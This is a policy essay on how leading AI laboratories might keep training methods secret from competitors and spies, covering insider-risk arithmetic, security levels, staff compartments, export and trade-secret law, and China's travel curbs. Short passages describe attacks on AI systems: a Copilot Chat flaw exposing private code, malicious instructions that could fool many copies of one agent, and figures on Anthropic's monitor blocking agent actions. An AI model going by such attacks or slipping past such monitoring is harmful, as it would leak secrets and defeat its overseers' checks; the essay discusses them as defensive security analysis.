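Suppose a compartment has 20 people and each has a 5 per cent chance of joining a competitor within two years. The chance that at least one does is 64 per cent. The 5 per cent is an assumption, but a modest one given the departure rates that SignalFire found. A company with ten such compartments should expect about six to lose someone to a competitor. The competitors would still have to piece the methods together from different people, which makes copying slower and more expensive.

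### The *AI 2027* forecast

Dean defined five levels of secrets security in April 2025, more than a year before RAND's levels appeared. A laboratory reaches a level if it has a 95 per cent chance of preventing the corresponding attacker from stealing even one valuable kilobyte. Dean's standard concerns the result, while RAND lists measures that a company can check off. The result matters more but is much harder to verify, because a company may never find out what leaked.

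In 2025 Dean thought that someone might be able to steal something important by bribing an office cleaner with $5,000. He expected about 2,000 people at the leading American company to have access to valuable recent methods in 2026, and did not expect security for offices and staff to improve much that year. In his scenario, the theft of a model's weights in early 2027 prompts the company and the government to cut that number to 200, and then to about 100 by the end of the year. The company can manage with so few because AI systems do much of the research. Dean doesn't expect the highest level of security for secrets until 2028, after the company has moved its researchers, disconnected its systems from outside networks and put AI systems in charge of much of the surveillance.

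Dean also estimates how many of these people are compromised, meaning they leak to the other side as spies or under coercion. He starts at 0.5 per cent, roughly the share of spies he assumes for the most important staff of the Manhattan Project, and raises it to 1 per cent in 2026. That would mean 10 to 20 compromised people among 2,000. He expects one of them to keep access until August 2027.

The formula for departures also gives the chance that at least one person is compromised, if each is compromised independently of the others:

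| People with access | Chance of at least one, if 1% are compromised | Chance of at least one, if 0.5% are compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 87% | 63% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% |
| 10 | 10% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 2% |

With 2,000 people, at least one would almost certainly be compromised. Cutting the number to 100 helps a great deal, but a laboratory still couldn't assume it had no spies. To meet Dean's 95 per cent standard through smaller numbers alone, it could trust only five to ten people with its methods. To meet it with 100 people, the rate of compromise would have to be no more than about one in 2,000, which is a tenth to a twentieth of what he estimates. Dean's highest level therefore depends mostly on surveillance and vetting that work far better than today's.

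His forecast that the last spy would lose access when the company cut the group from 200 people to 100 is also optimistic. If the company chose whom to keep without knowing who was loyal, a lone spy would have a 50% chance of keeping access.

Treating each employee's chance of being a spy as independent is a simplification. A spy might recruit her friends, which would concentrate spies in a few teams. For the same average rate, this lowers the chance that a laboratory has any spies but makes the damage worse if it does. A foreign intelligence service would also focus on the people who still had access, so the rate among the last 100 could be higher than among the original 2,000.

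Dean mentions that competitors can hire people who know the secrets, but his count of compromised employees leaves out those who lawfully change jobs or talk too freely. A researcher is probably much more likely to join a competitor than to become a spy. But a spy can do more damage because she can keep passing on new methods for as long as she stays, whereas a researcher who leaves learns nothing more from her old employer.

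### What laboratories were doing in 2025 and 2026

The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its internal security, partly in response to DeepSeek's success. The newspaper described a practice called information tenting. While OpenAI was developing its o1 reasoning model, code-named Strawberry, employees had to check that a colleague was in the "Strawberry tent" before discussing the project in shared office space. The company also kept some of its technology on offline computers and used fingerprint scanners to control access to certain rooms.

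A tent resembles one of RAND's ISL3 compartments, and RAND lists fingerprint scanners at ISL4. OpenAI had therefore adopted some measures from the stricter levels, though it may not have met all the requirements of either. If the hearsay about Q* is right, the tent may help explain why the method stayed fairly private for months.

OpenAI's changes and Anthropic's plans for staff clearances and isolated research environments suggest that Dean somewhat underestimated how much laboratories would do by 2026. But he asked whether a laboratory could stop an attacker with $1 million from stealing one kilobyte, and no laboratory has published evidence that it could.

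Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are vague about current practice. They suggest that most leading developers may already have many of the measures at the lower levels, but in a heading they call their ISL1 example, where any employee can open any team's files, current best practice. They don't name a laboratory in either place.

Dean's figure of 2,000 people is also impossible to check, because laboratories do not publish how many of their staff know recent methods. Dean was roughly right that China would be about six months behind in 2026. He also expected China to start merging its AI companies into one national project around mid-year, but DeepSeek and Moonshot were still releasing separate models.

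Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the outside evaluators Anthropic plans to embed would get access to its systems and data comparable to employees' access. If the company divided its methods into compartments, it would have to decide whether to let one evaluator see several of them. An evaluator confined to one compartment might miss a danger that arises from combining the work of two.

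### When AI systems do the research

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Claude "leads" a task if it can do most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. In February the share was less than 1 per cent, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. In August, Claude either led or worked closely with people on more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic made these estimates itself, using Slack messages and other internal records.

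Automation could reduce the number of people who need to know a method in detail. A supervisor might ask an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, to find a cheaper way to train a model, then check the result without learning every setting. But she would still know what the agent had tried and whether it worked, which is the part she could most easily pass on in conversation. Automation may therefore keep people from learning the details of a method long before it keeps them from learning the basic ideas.

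The agents leave written records of those details. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an AI safety project, published by Anthropic in April 2026, in which nine Claude agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and posted their findings in a shared forum. After a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing, the agents closed 97 per cent of the performance gap the project targeted. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent of it in a week.

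Much of what two people learn in a week of experiments stays in their heads, including which ideas failed. The agents' forum held their findings as text. Anthropic chose to publish this project, but if a secret project used a similar forum, a thief who copied it could get the successful method and a record of the ideas that failed.

A company can protect these records with many of the measures it uses for weights, such as short access lists, monitored servers and isolated networks. Limits on outbound data are less useful, because a thief could use an AI model to find the most useful page and copy only that. At 100 kilobytes a second, this would take a fraction of a second. Copying all the records would take much longer. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August. If each wrote four megabytes of text a day, they would produce 120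 gigabytes, which would take two weeks to copy at the same speed.

Some methods may also end up in the weights. If a company trains a coding assistant on its own code and research notes, a thief who steals the assistant might be able to learn what they contain by questioning it. A theft of weights would then be more damaging, because the thief would get help with training the next model as well as a copy of the current one. Securing the weights would also protect the methods, which strengthens the case for guarding weights first.

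Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an AI assistant with access to all of a company's code might show employees lines from compartments they aren't allowed to enter. In 2025, security researchers found a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat that let attackers extract code and passwords from private projects. At ISL2, RAND wants companies to review any use of sensitive methods as training data and to keep the resulting models inside the same security boundary as the methods. At ISL4, it bans the use of assistants for sensitive work if they send code to an outside provider. A company could give each compartment a separate assistant, but then no assistant could draw on all of the company's work.

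AI agents don't resign or have friends at rival companies, and a company can record everything they do. According to Mint, Anthropic's monitoring system checks every action by its agents before they carry it out. In August it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see roughly 50 of them. These figures cover every kind of suspicious behaviour, so they don't measure how often an agent tried to send secrets out.

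The odds calculated for employees would not apply to AI agents, because copies of the same model share the same weaknesses. A malicious instruction that fools one copy may fool thousands.

### One national project or several companies

Some people propose merging the leading American or Western laboratories into a single AGI project, partly because it might be easier to secure. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined this idea in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they describe as a rough research note. One project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money for security than any single company has, and probably better access to government protection.

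A merged project would also be a more attractive target. Hadshar and Davidson think foreign governments might attack it earlier and with more resources, before its defences were finished. The American government could instead provide strong security for several separate companies, or require them to pay for it themselves. They therefore can't tell whether merging would make the theft of weights less likely overall. They think it would do more to stop weaker groups than to stop China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have more reason to try.

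Their analysis mainly concerns weights, but one of their points matters even more for methods. Some weaknesses grow with the number of projects and others with the number of people and buildings, so a very large single project could be more exposed than several smaller ones.

Suppose three companies have each discovered the same method, 100 people at each company know it, and each person has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised. The chance that at least one of the 300 is compromised is 95 per cent. Merging the companies into one project would reduce that risk only if fewer people knew the method. If only 100 people knew, the chance would fall to 63 per cent. But a national project in a hurry to beat China might hire more people instead.

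A merged project could also lose more through a single spy. If the three companies had discovered different methods, a spy at one of them before the merger would have learned only that company's methods. Strict compartments could limit the loss, but they would also remove some of the benefit of merging, since one reason to merge is to let researchers use each other's discoveries.

The merger would clearly help keep methods secret, because researchers would no longer have a rival American laboratory to join. They could still go abroad, found a company or return to a university. Ending moves between American companies would protect a lead over China only to the extent that methods now reach China through those companies.

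Forethought tentatively concludes that merging would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate too much power. With no competing project, fewer independent experts would be able to recognise and expose misconduct. Strict compartments would make this worse. RAND includes whistleblower protection from ISL2 upwards, but a researcher at ISL5 who doesn't know who works in the next compartment is unlikely to discover that the people there are building something dangerous.

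## Laws and policies on where researchers may work

A laboratory can't stop a researcher from resigning, but governments can restrict some of what she does next. A court can order her to keep a secret, a licensing office can bar her from working for certain foreign companies, and border officials can stop her from leaving the country. The United States makes little use of these powers over AI researchers, while China now stops some of its own from travelling without permission.

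### What trade-secret law can punish

Prosecutors charged Linwei Ding under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 with trade-secret theft, which carries up to ten years in prison, and economic espionage, which carries up to 15. The Act treats information as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it is valuable because others do not know it. A training method can meet that definition even if a researcher carries it only in her memory, but general skill, such as the ability to recognize a failing training run, does not.

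Companies can also sue in federal court under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. A judge may order a former employee not to use a secret, but may not stop her from taking a job just because of what she knows. Some states let judges block the job itself. In 1995 a federal appeals court, applying Illinois law, upheld an order that kept a PepsiCo manager out of a new post at Quaker for about five months, reasoning that he could hardly avoid using PepsiCo's plans there. A California court rejected that reasoning in 2002. An employer in California therefore needs evidence that someone has misused a secret or threatens to, and by the time it has that evidence, the competitor may already know the method.

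Trade secret law allows competitors to discover a method independently or work it out from a product. American prosecutors face a further obstacle if a researcher has moved to China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States.

### Non-competes and paid absence

To enforce a non-compete clause, an employer has to prove only where the researcher now works. California has refused to enforce almost all such clauses since 1872, and a state law that took effect in 2024 extends that refusal to contracts that employees signed elsewhere.

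English courts will enforce a non-compete if it is no wider than the employer reasonably needs. In April 2025 *Business Insider* reported that Google DeepMind had put non-competes in some British staff's contracts, barring them from working for competitors for six months, or a year for some senior researchers, while keeping them on full pay. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind staff regularly asked him how to escape these clauses, and he urged people not to sign them.

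A long enough wait between jobs could protect a lead. In the earlier worked example, a steady flow of recruits reduced the lead from 15.1 months to 11.4. If every recruit had to wait six months and the follower had no other source, the lead would be 12.6 months. A year's wait would restore the full 15.1 months. But the follower has other sources, including published papers, and an English court would struggle to enforce a clause against someone already working in China.

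The wait also reduces the value of tacit knowledge less than that of recipes. A particular setting may be obsolete after a year, but a researcher's judgement about which experiments are worth running is probably still useful.

### American export rules and conversations

American export law can apply to a conversation inside an American office. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls on goods and technology with civilian and military uses. BIS's *What is a deemed export?* explains that giving controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's country of nationality. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* applies the same rule to source code. The transfer can happen through an oral briefing, a demonstration or a site visit, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. U.S. citizens, permanent residents and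 people with refugee or asylum status don't count as foreign persons.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) listed applying abroad "personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States" as a way to release technology, which came close to describing a job move. The Bureau of Industry and Security dropped that phrase when it rewrote the definition in 2016, though oral exchanges still count as releases.

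US export rules exempt published information and fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. An AI laboratory's secret methods fit neither exemption, but an engineer in San Francisco can usually explain them to a Chinese colleague without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires one only for certain users and uses or for technology on its control list, which doesn't include general methods of training language models.

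BIS once listed the weights of the most powerful closed models, under a classification created by the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Four months later, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. A new rule formally removed the classification on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The export rules had focused on weights, as the companies' plans do, and now list neither weights nor training methods.

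If BIS listed training methods, laboratories would need licences before Chinese citizens on temporary visas could do much of their work. Many laboratories would probably move those researchers to other projects or stop hiring them.

### Working for a Chinese developer

The nearest American precedent for restricting where researchers work is the chip rule of October 2022. It applies to "US persons", including citizens and permanent residents wherever they live. ArentFox Schiff's *US Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* predicted that it would be very difficult, if not impossible, for them to work in engineering research for Chinese chip and supercomputer companies.

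The rule is narrower than that prediction. Under eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, a US person needs a licence to approve, deliver or service equipment and other items for Chinese factories that make advanced chips. BIS presumes that it will refuse such a licence. It exempts people who work for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries, so an American who couldn't repair a machine for a Chinese employer may be able to do so for a Dutch one.

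Some people can escape the rule by changing nationality. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, had been an American citizen, but the company's annual report for 2024 listed him as Chinese. A similar rule for AI would also not cover many of the researchers the government worries about most, because a Chinese citizen on a temporary visa stops being a US person after leaving the country.

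BIS extended part of this approach to AI in May 2025. It warned that US persons may need a licence for any "contract, service, or employment" that could help train AI models for companies based in China, if they know the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction (BIS, 2025). An American who joins a Chinese laboratory to build a general chatbot would not normally meet that condition, even if the company later sold the model to the army.

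Members of Congress have proposed broader restrictions. The ENFORCE Act of 2024 would have let BIS require US persons to get licences for activities connected with certain AI systems. A House committee approved it by 43 votes to three, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. Senator Josh Hawley's bill of January 2025 would have prohibited Americans from doing AI research in China or with Chinese organisations, but it has not become law.

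The November 2026 rule concerns hardware. BIS (2026) said it was meant to stop foreign companies from getting around chip controls by renting computing power in third countries. It imposes duties on suppliers and holders of advanced chips, including data centre operators (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). By December 2026, the United States appears to have adopted no general restriction on taking a job with a Chinese AI developer.

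### China's limits on its own researchers

China pays researchers to return and restricts travel by some who live there. Reuters reported in 2023 that Qiming, a successor to the Thousand Talents recruitment programme, typically offered signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help buying a home. In October 2025 China introduced a visa for young foreign scientists and engineers.

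Money has attracted good scientists but not usually the very best. In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Shi, Liu and Wang found that recruits to a Thousand Talents scheme for young researchers were strong but, as a group, had been less productive before returning than the top category of their peers. After returning to China, they published more, largely because they had more funding and bigger teams. The study covered university science, so it can't show how a researcher at a leading AI company would respond to a similar offer.

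By May 2026, some AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. The authorities selected people by their importance to the country, not only by seniority or employer. In September 2026, The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed approval too. Both articles rely on unnamed sources, and neither gives the number of people affected.

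New rules from China's State Council took effect on 15 September. Officials can now stop a citizen from leaving the country if that person breaks the rules on technology exports or endangers "industrial or technological security". Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore said such terms "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted" (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

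China is also preparing to control methods directly. On 16 October it published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export it would ban or license, 23 of them connected with AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says the draft would require licences for the weights of leading models and for unpublished source code, architecture and techniques for optimising training. The draft covers any model that took at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on one of several measures. Only four Chinese models had passed the size threshold by 20 October, and ChinaTalk knew of none past the computing threshold.

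CNews' *Китай ограничит вывоз технологий* (2026) reports that the draft distinguishes customers who only use a Chinese AI service from foreign companies that obtain the models, data or expertise needed to run or copy it. It also cites a Reuters report that China might approve the list by the end of 2026. Companies already have to register certain transfers. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) notes that research already in the public domain would remain exempt, so the draft would not restrict DeepSeek's published R1 recipe.

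If China adopts the list, an engineer who gave a listed training method to a foreign company could be breaking the technology-export rules, and officials could then stop her from leaving the country. This would deal with remembered knowledge more directly than anything in American law, but only by restricting the engineer's travel.

The restrictions have drawbacks for China. The Straits Times notes that they may make recruitment and retention harder, and that engineers with global ambitions may go abroad earlier in their careers, before they become important enough for the authorities to stop them. The restrictions may also incidentally protect American secrets, since a Chinese researcher who can't attend a conference in California can't pick up gossip there. Li, an analyst at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, thinks restrictions by both countries will affect students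 and mid-career engineers more than the elite. Li said in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) that tacit knowledge stops moving.

### The case for attracting researchers

Many people think the United States would protect its lead better by attracting foreign researchers than by restricting them. Lohn urged Congress to make visa programmes more welcoming and admit foreign students. He sees each researcher who stays as a gain for the United States and a loss for the country she left, and argues that some American policies have helped China's recruiters by driving researchers away.

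American AI depends heavily on researchers who studied in China. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Of the top researchers working at American institutions, 38 per cent had a first degree from a Chinese university and 37 per cent from an American one. The count includes universities as well as companies, so the share at the leading laboratories could differ.

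Most Chinese researchers who come to the United States have stayed. Corrigan, Dunham and Zwetsloot of Georgetown University found in 2022 that about 90 per cent of Chinese citizens who earned American doctorates in science and engineering between 2000 and 2015 still lived in the country in early 2017. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace later traced 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did in 2025. The group shrank by only about 2.3 per cent a year, through a pandemic and worsening relations between the two countries.

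In *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute draws a different conclusion from the 38 per cent figure. He calls unvetted foreign nationals at AI companies a "tremendous insider threat", pointing out that Chinese law requires citizens to cooperate with state intelligence and that Chinese agents pressure researchers abroad. This pressure is a real concern, particularly for someone with family in China. But a first degree from a Chinese university does not prove Chinese nationality, let alone disloyalty, and many of these researchers have since become American citizens or permanent residents.

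Excluding them would also be a poor way to stop leaks. Suppose a laboratory with 2,000 people who know its methods removed 38 per cent of them, leaving 1,240. Even if only one in 1,000 of the rest were compromised, a tenth of Dean's estimate for 2026, the chance of at least one spy would still be 71 per cent. The laboratory would have lost more than a third of its researchers, and some of those removed would look for work in China. It would lose far fewer researchers by vetting everyone with access.

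In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of more than 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and only about a quarter had ever been affiliated with an American institution. Restrictions on American laboratories' staff would not have directly affected most of DeepSeek's researchers, and a more generous American visa policy would have mattered only to those who wanted to leave China.

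### Scientists who left after the China Initiative

The US Justice Department started the China Initiative in November 2018 to combat economic espionage and ended it in February 2022. *MIT Technology Review* examined 77 of its cases in 2021 and found that only about a quarter included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. In many of the others, prosecutors accused academics of hiding links to Chinese institutions. Nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage.

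In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Xie, Lin and colleagues used the addresses on published papers to follow scientists of Chinese descent who had begun their careers in the United States. They found that departures rose after the initiative began. Among those who left, the share going to China rose from 48 per cent in 2010 to 67 per cent in 2021. The researchers also surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, of whom 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country.

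These results can't isolate the initiative's effect. Chinese universities were offering better salaries and laboratories at the same time, and the pandemic disrupted careers and travel. The survey asked people how they felt, and most of those who considered leaving had not left. Still, frightened scientists are easier to recruit, and the timing of the departures fits the scientists' own accounts. The evidence is weaker for researchers at AI companies, because the initiative mostly investigated academics and these companies pay far more than universities in either country.

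The idea still has supporters in Congress. The House of Representatives voted in September 2024 to create a similar programme, but the Senate did not pass the bill.

### When one departure matters

High average retention does little to protect a laboratory if a single researcher can leave with its best methods. In the Carnegie figures, keeping 87 of 100 leading researchers still meant losing 13. Mahmood quotes Aschenbrenner's warning that someone with "all the secrets in their head" could accept $100 million from a Chinese laboratory at any time. That sum is now plausible, since Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of that size.

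Qian Xuesen is the most famous example of how much one person's departure can matter. He came to the United States from China in 1935, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and advised the American military on rockets during the Second World War. In 1950, during the anti-communist scare, the government revoked his security clearance because it suspected he belonged to the Communist Party, which he denied. When he tried to visit China, American officials detained him.

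The US government kept Qian under restrictions for five years, partly so that his secret knowledge would go out of date. It deported him in 1955 after negotiations with China that also concerned American prisoners. He then led China's missile programme, and in 1970 China launched its first satellite. Dan Kimball, who had opposed letting Qian go when he was a senior Navy official, later called the treatment of Qian "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

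Five years of enforced delay may have made Qian's secrets less valuable, but he kept his ability to train engineers and organise a rocket programme. A six- or 12-month non-compete for AI researchers would have the same weakness. The Soviet Union also contributed to China's success by supplying missiles, designs and advisers in the late 1950s. The case still supports both sides of the argument, because Qian's departure mattered a great deal but happened because the American government had driven him away after 20 years in the country.

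### Britain's ban on emigrating artisans

Britain tried for more than a century to stop skilled workers from taking industrial methods abroad. Parliament passed the first general ban in 1719, after recruiters had taken craftsmen to France and Russia. Recruiters risked fines and prison. An artisan abroad who ignored an official warning to return within six months could lose his property in Britain and his rights as a subject. Later laws raised the penalties and banned the export of many machines.

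Samuel Slater left England in 1789 despite British laws against skilled workers emigrating. He had trained in a mill that used Richard Arkwright's cotton-spinning machines, and he carried the designs to America in his memory. By the end of 1790 he had similar machines running in Pawtucket, Rhode Island, for a firm that had already tried imitations of Arkwright's equipment and failed because it had no one who knew how to make the system work.

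In *Damming the Flood* (1977), the historian David Jeremy found that the ban did little to stop the outflow in its later decades. Customs officers could search a ship for machinery, but they could not easily tell a mechanic from a farm labourer. Parliament repealed the ban on emigration in 1824 but kept restrictions on exporting machinery until 1843.

A modern government could enforce such a ban better than Britain could in 1789. China can check a named engineer against a list at the airport, which no British customs officer could do then. Britain also remained the leading textile producer long after Slater left, because a rival needed capital, factories and thousands of trained workers as well as the design. An AI developer with far more chips than its rivals has similar, partial protection if its training methods leak.

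### Job moves and innovation in Silicon Valley

Restricting job moves can also slow the leader's own progress. In *Regional Advantage* (1994), AnnaLee Saxenian argued that Silicon Valley overtook Boston's technology industry partly because its engineers moved freely and shared what they knew. In 1999, the law professor Ronald Gilson attributed much of that movement to California's refusal to enforce non-competes. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006) found that computer-industry workers changed employers more often in Silicon Valley than in computer clusters outside California. But they found no similar difference in California's other industries, so the law cannot be the whole explanation.

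Changes in other states' laws offer a better test. Michigan accidentally made non-competes enforceable in 1985 when it repealed an older statute. Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015) found that inventors, especially the most cited, then became more likely to leave for states that did not enforce non-competes. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023) studied many changes in state non-compete laws across the country and estimated that a typical increase in enforceability reduced citation-weighted patenting by 16 to 19 per cent over the following decade.

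Non-competes also benefit employers. Conti (2014) found that companies in states with stronger enforcement took on riskier research, perhaps because they were less afraid that staff would take the results elsewhere. And patents are a crude measure of progress at AI laboratories.

If a six-month wait between employers made the leader's methods improve 16 per cent more slowly, though, the policy would do more harm than good after roughly a year and a half. In the worked example, the wait adds about 1.2 months to the lead, but the slower research shortens it by about 0.8 months every year.

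A ban only on joining Chinese developers would do much less harm, because researchers could still move freely between American companies, and few at American laboratories seem to want jobs at Chinese developers. But movement between American companies also increases the number of people who know each method, and the ban would not stop a Chinese citizen who had learned one from returning to China.
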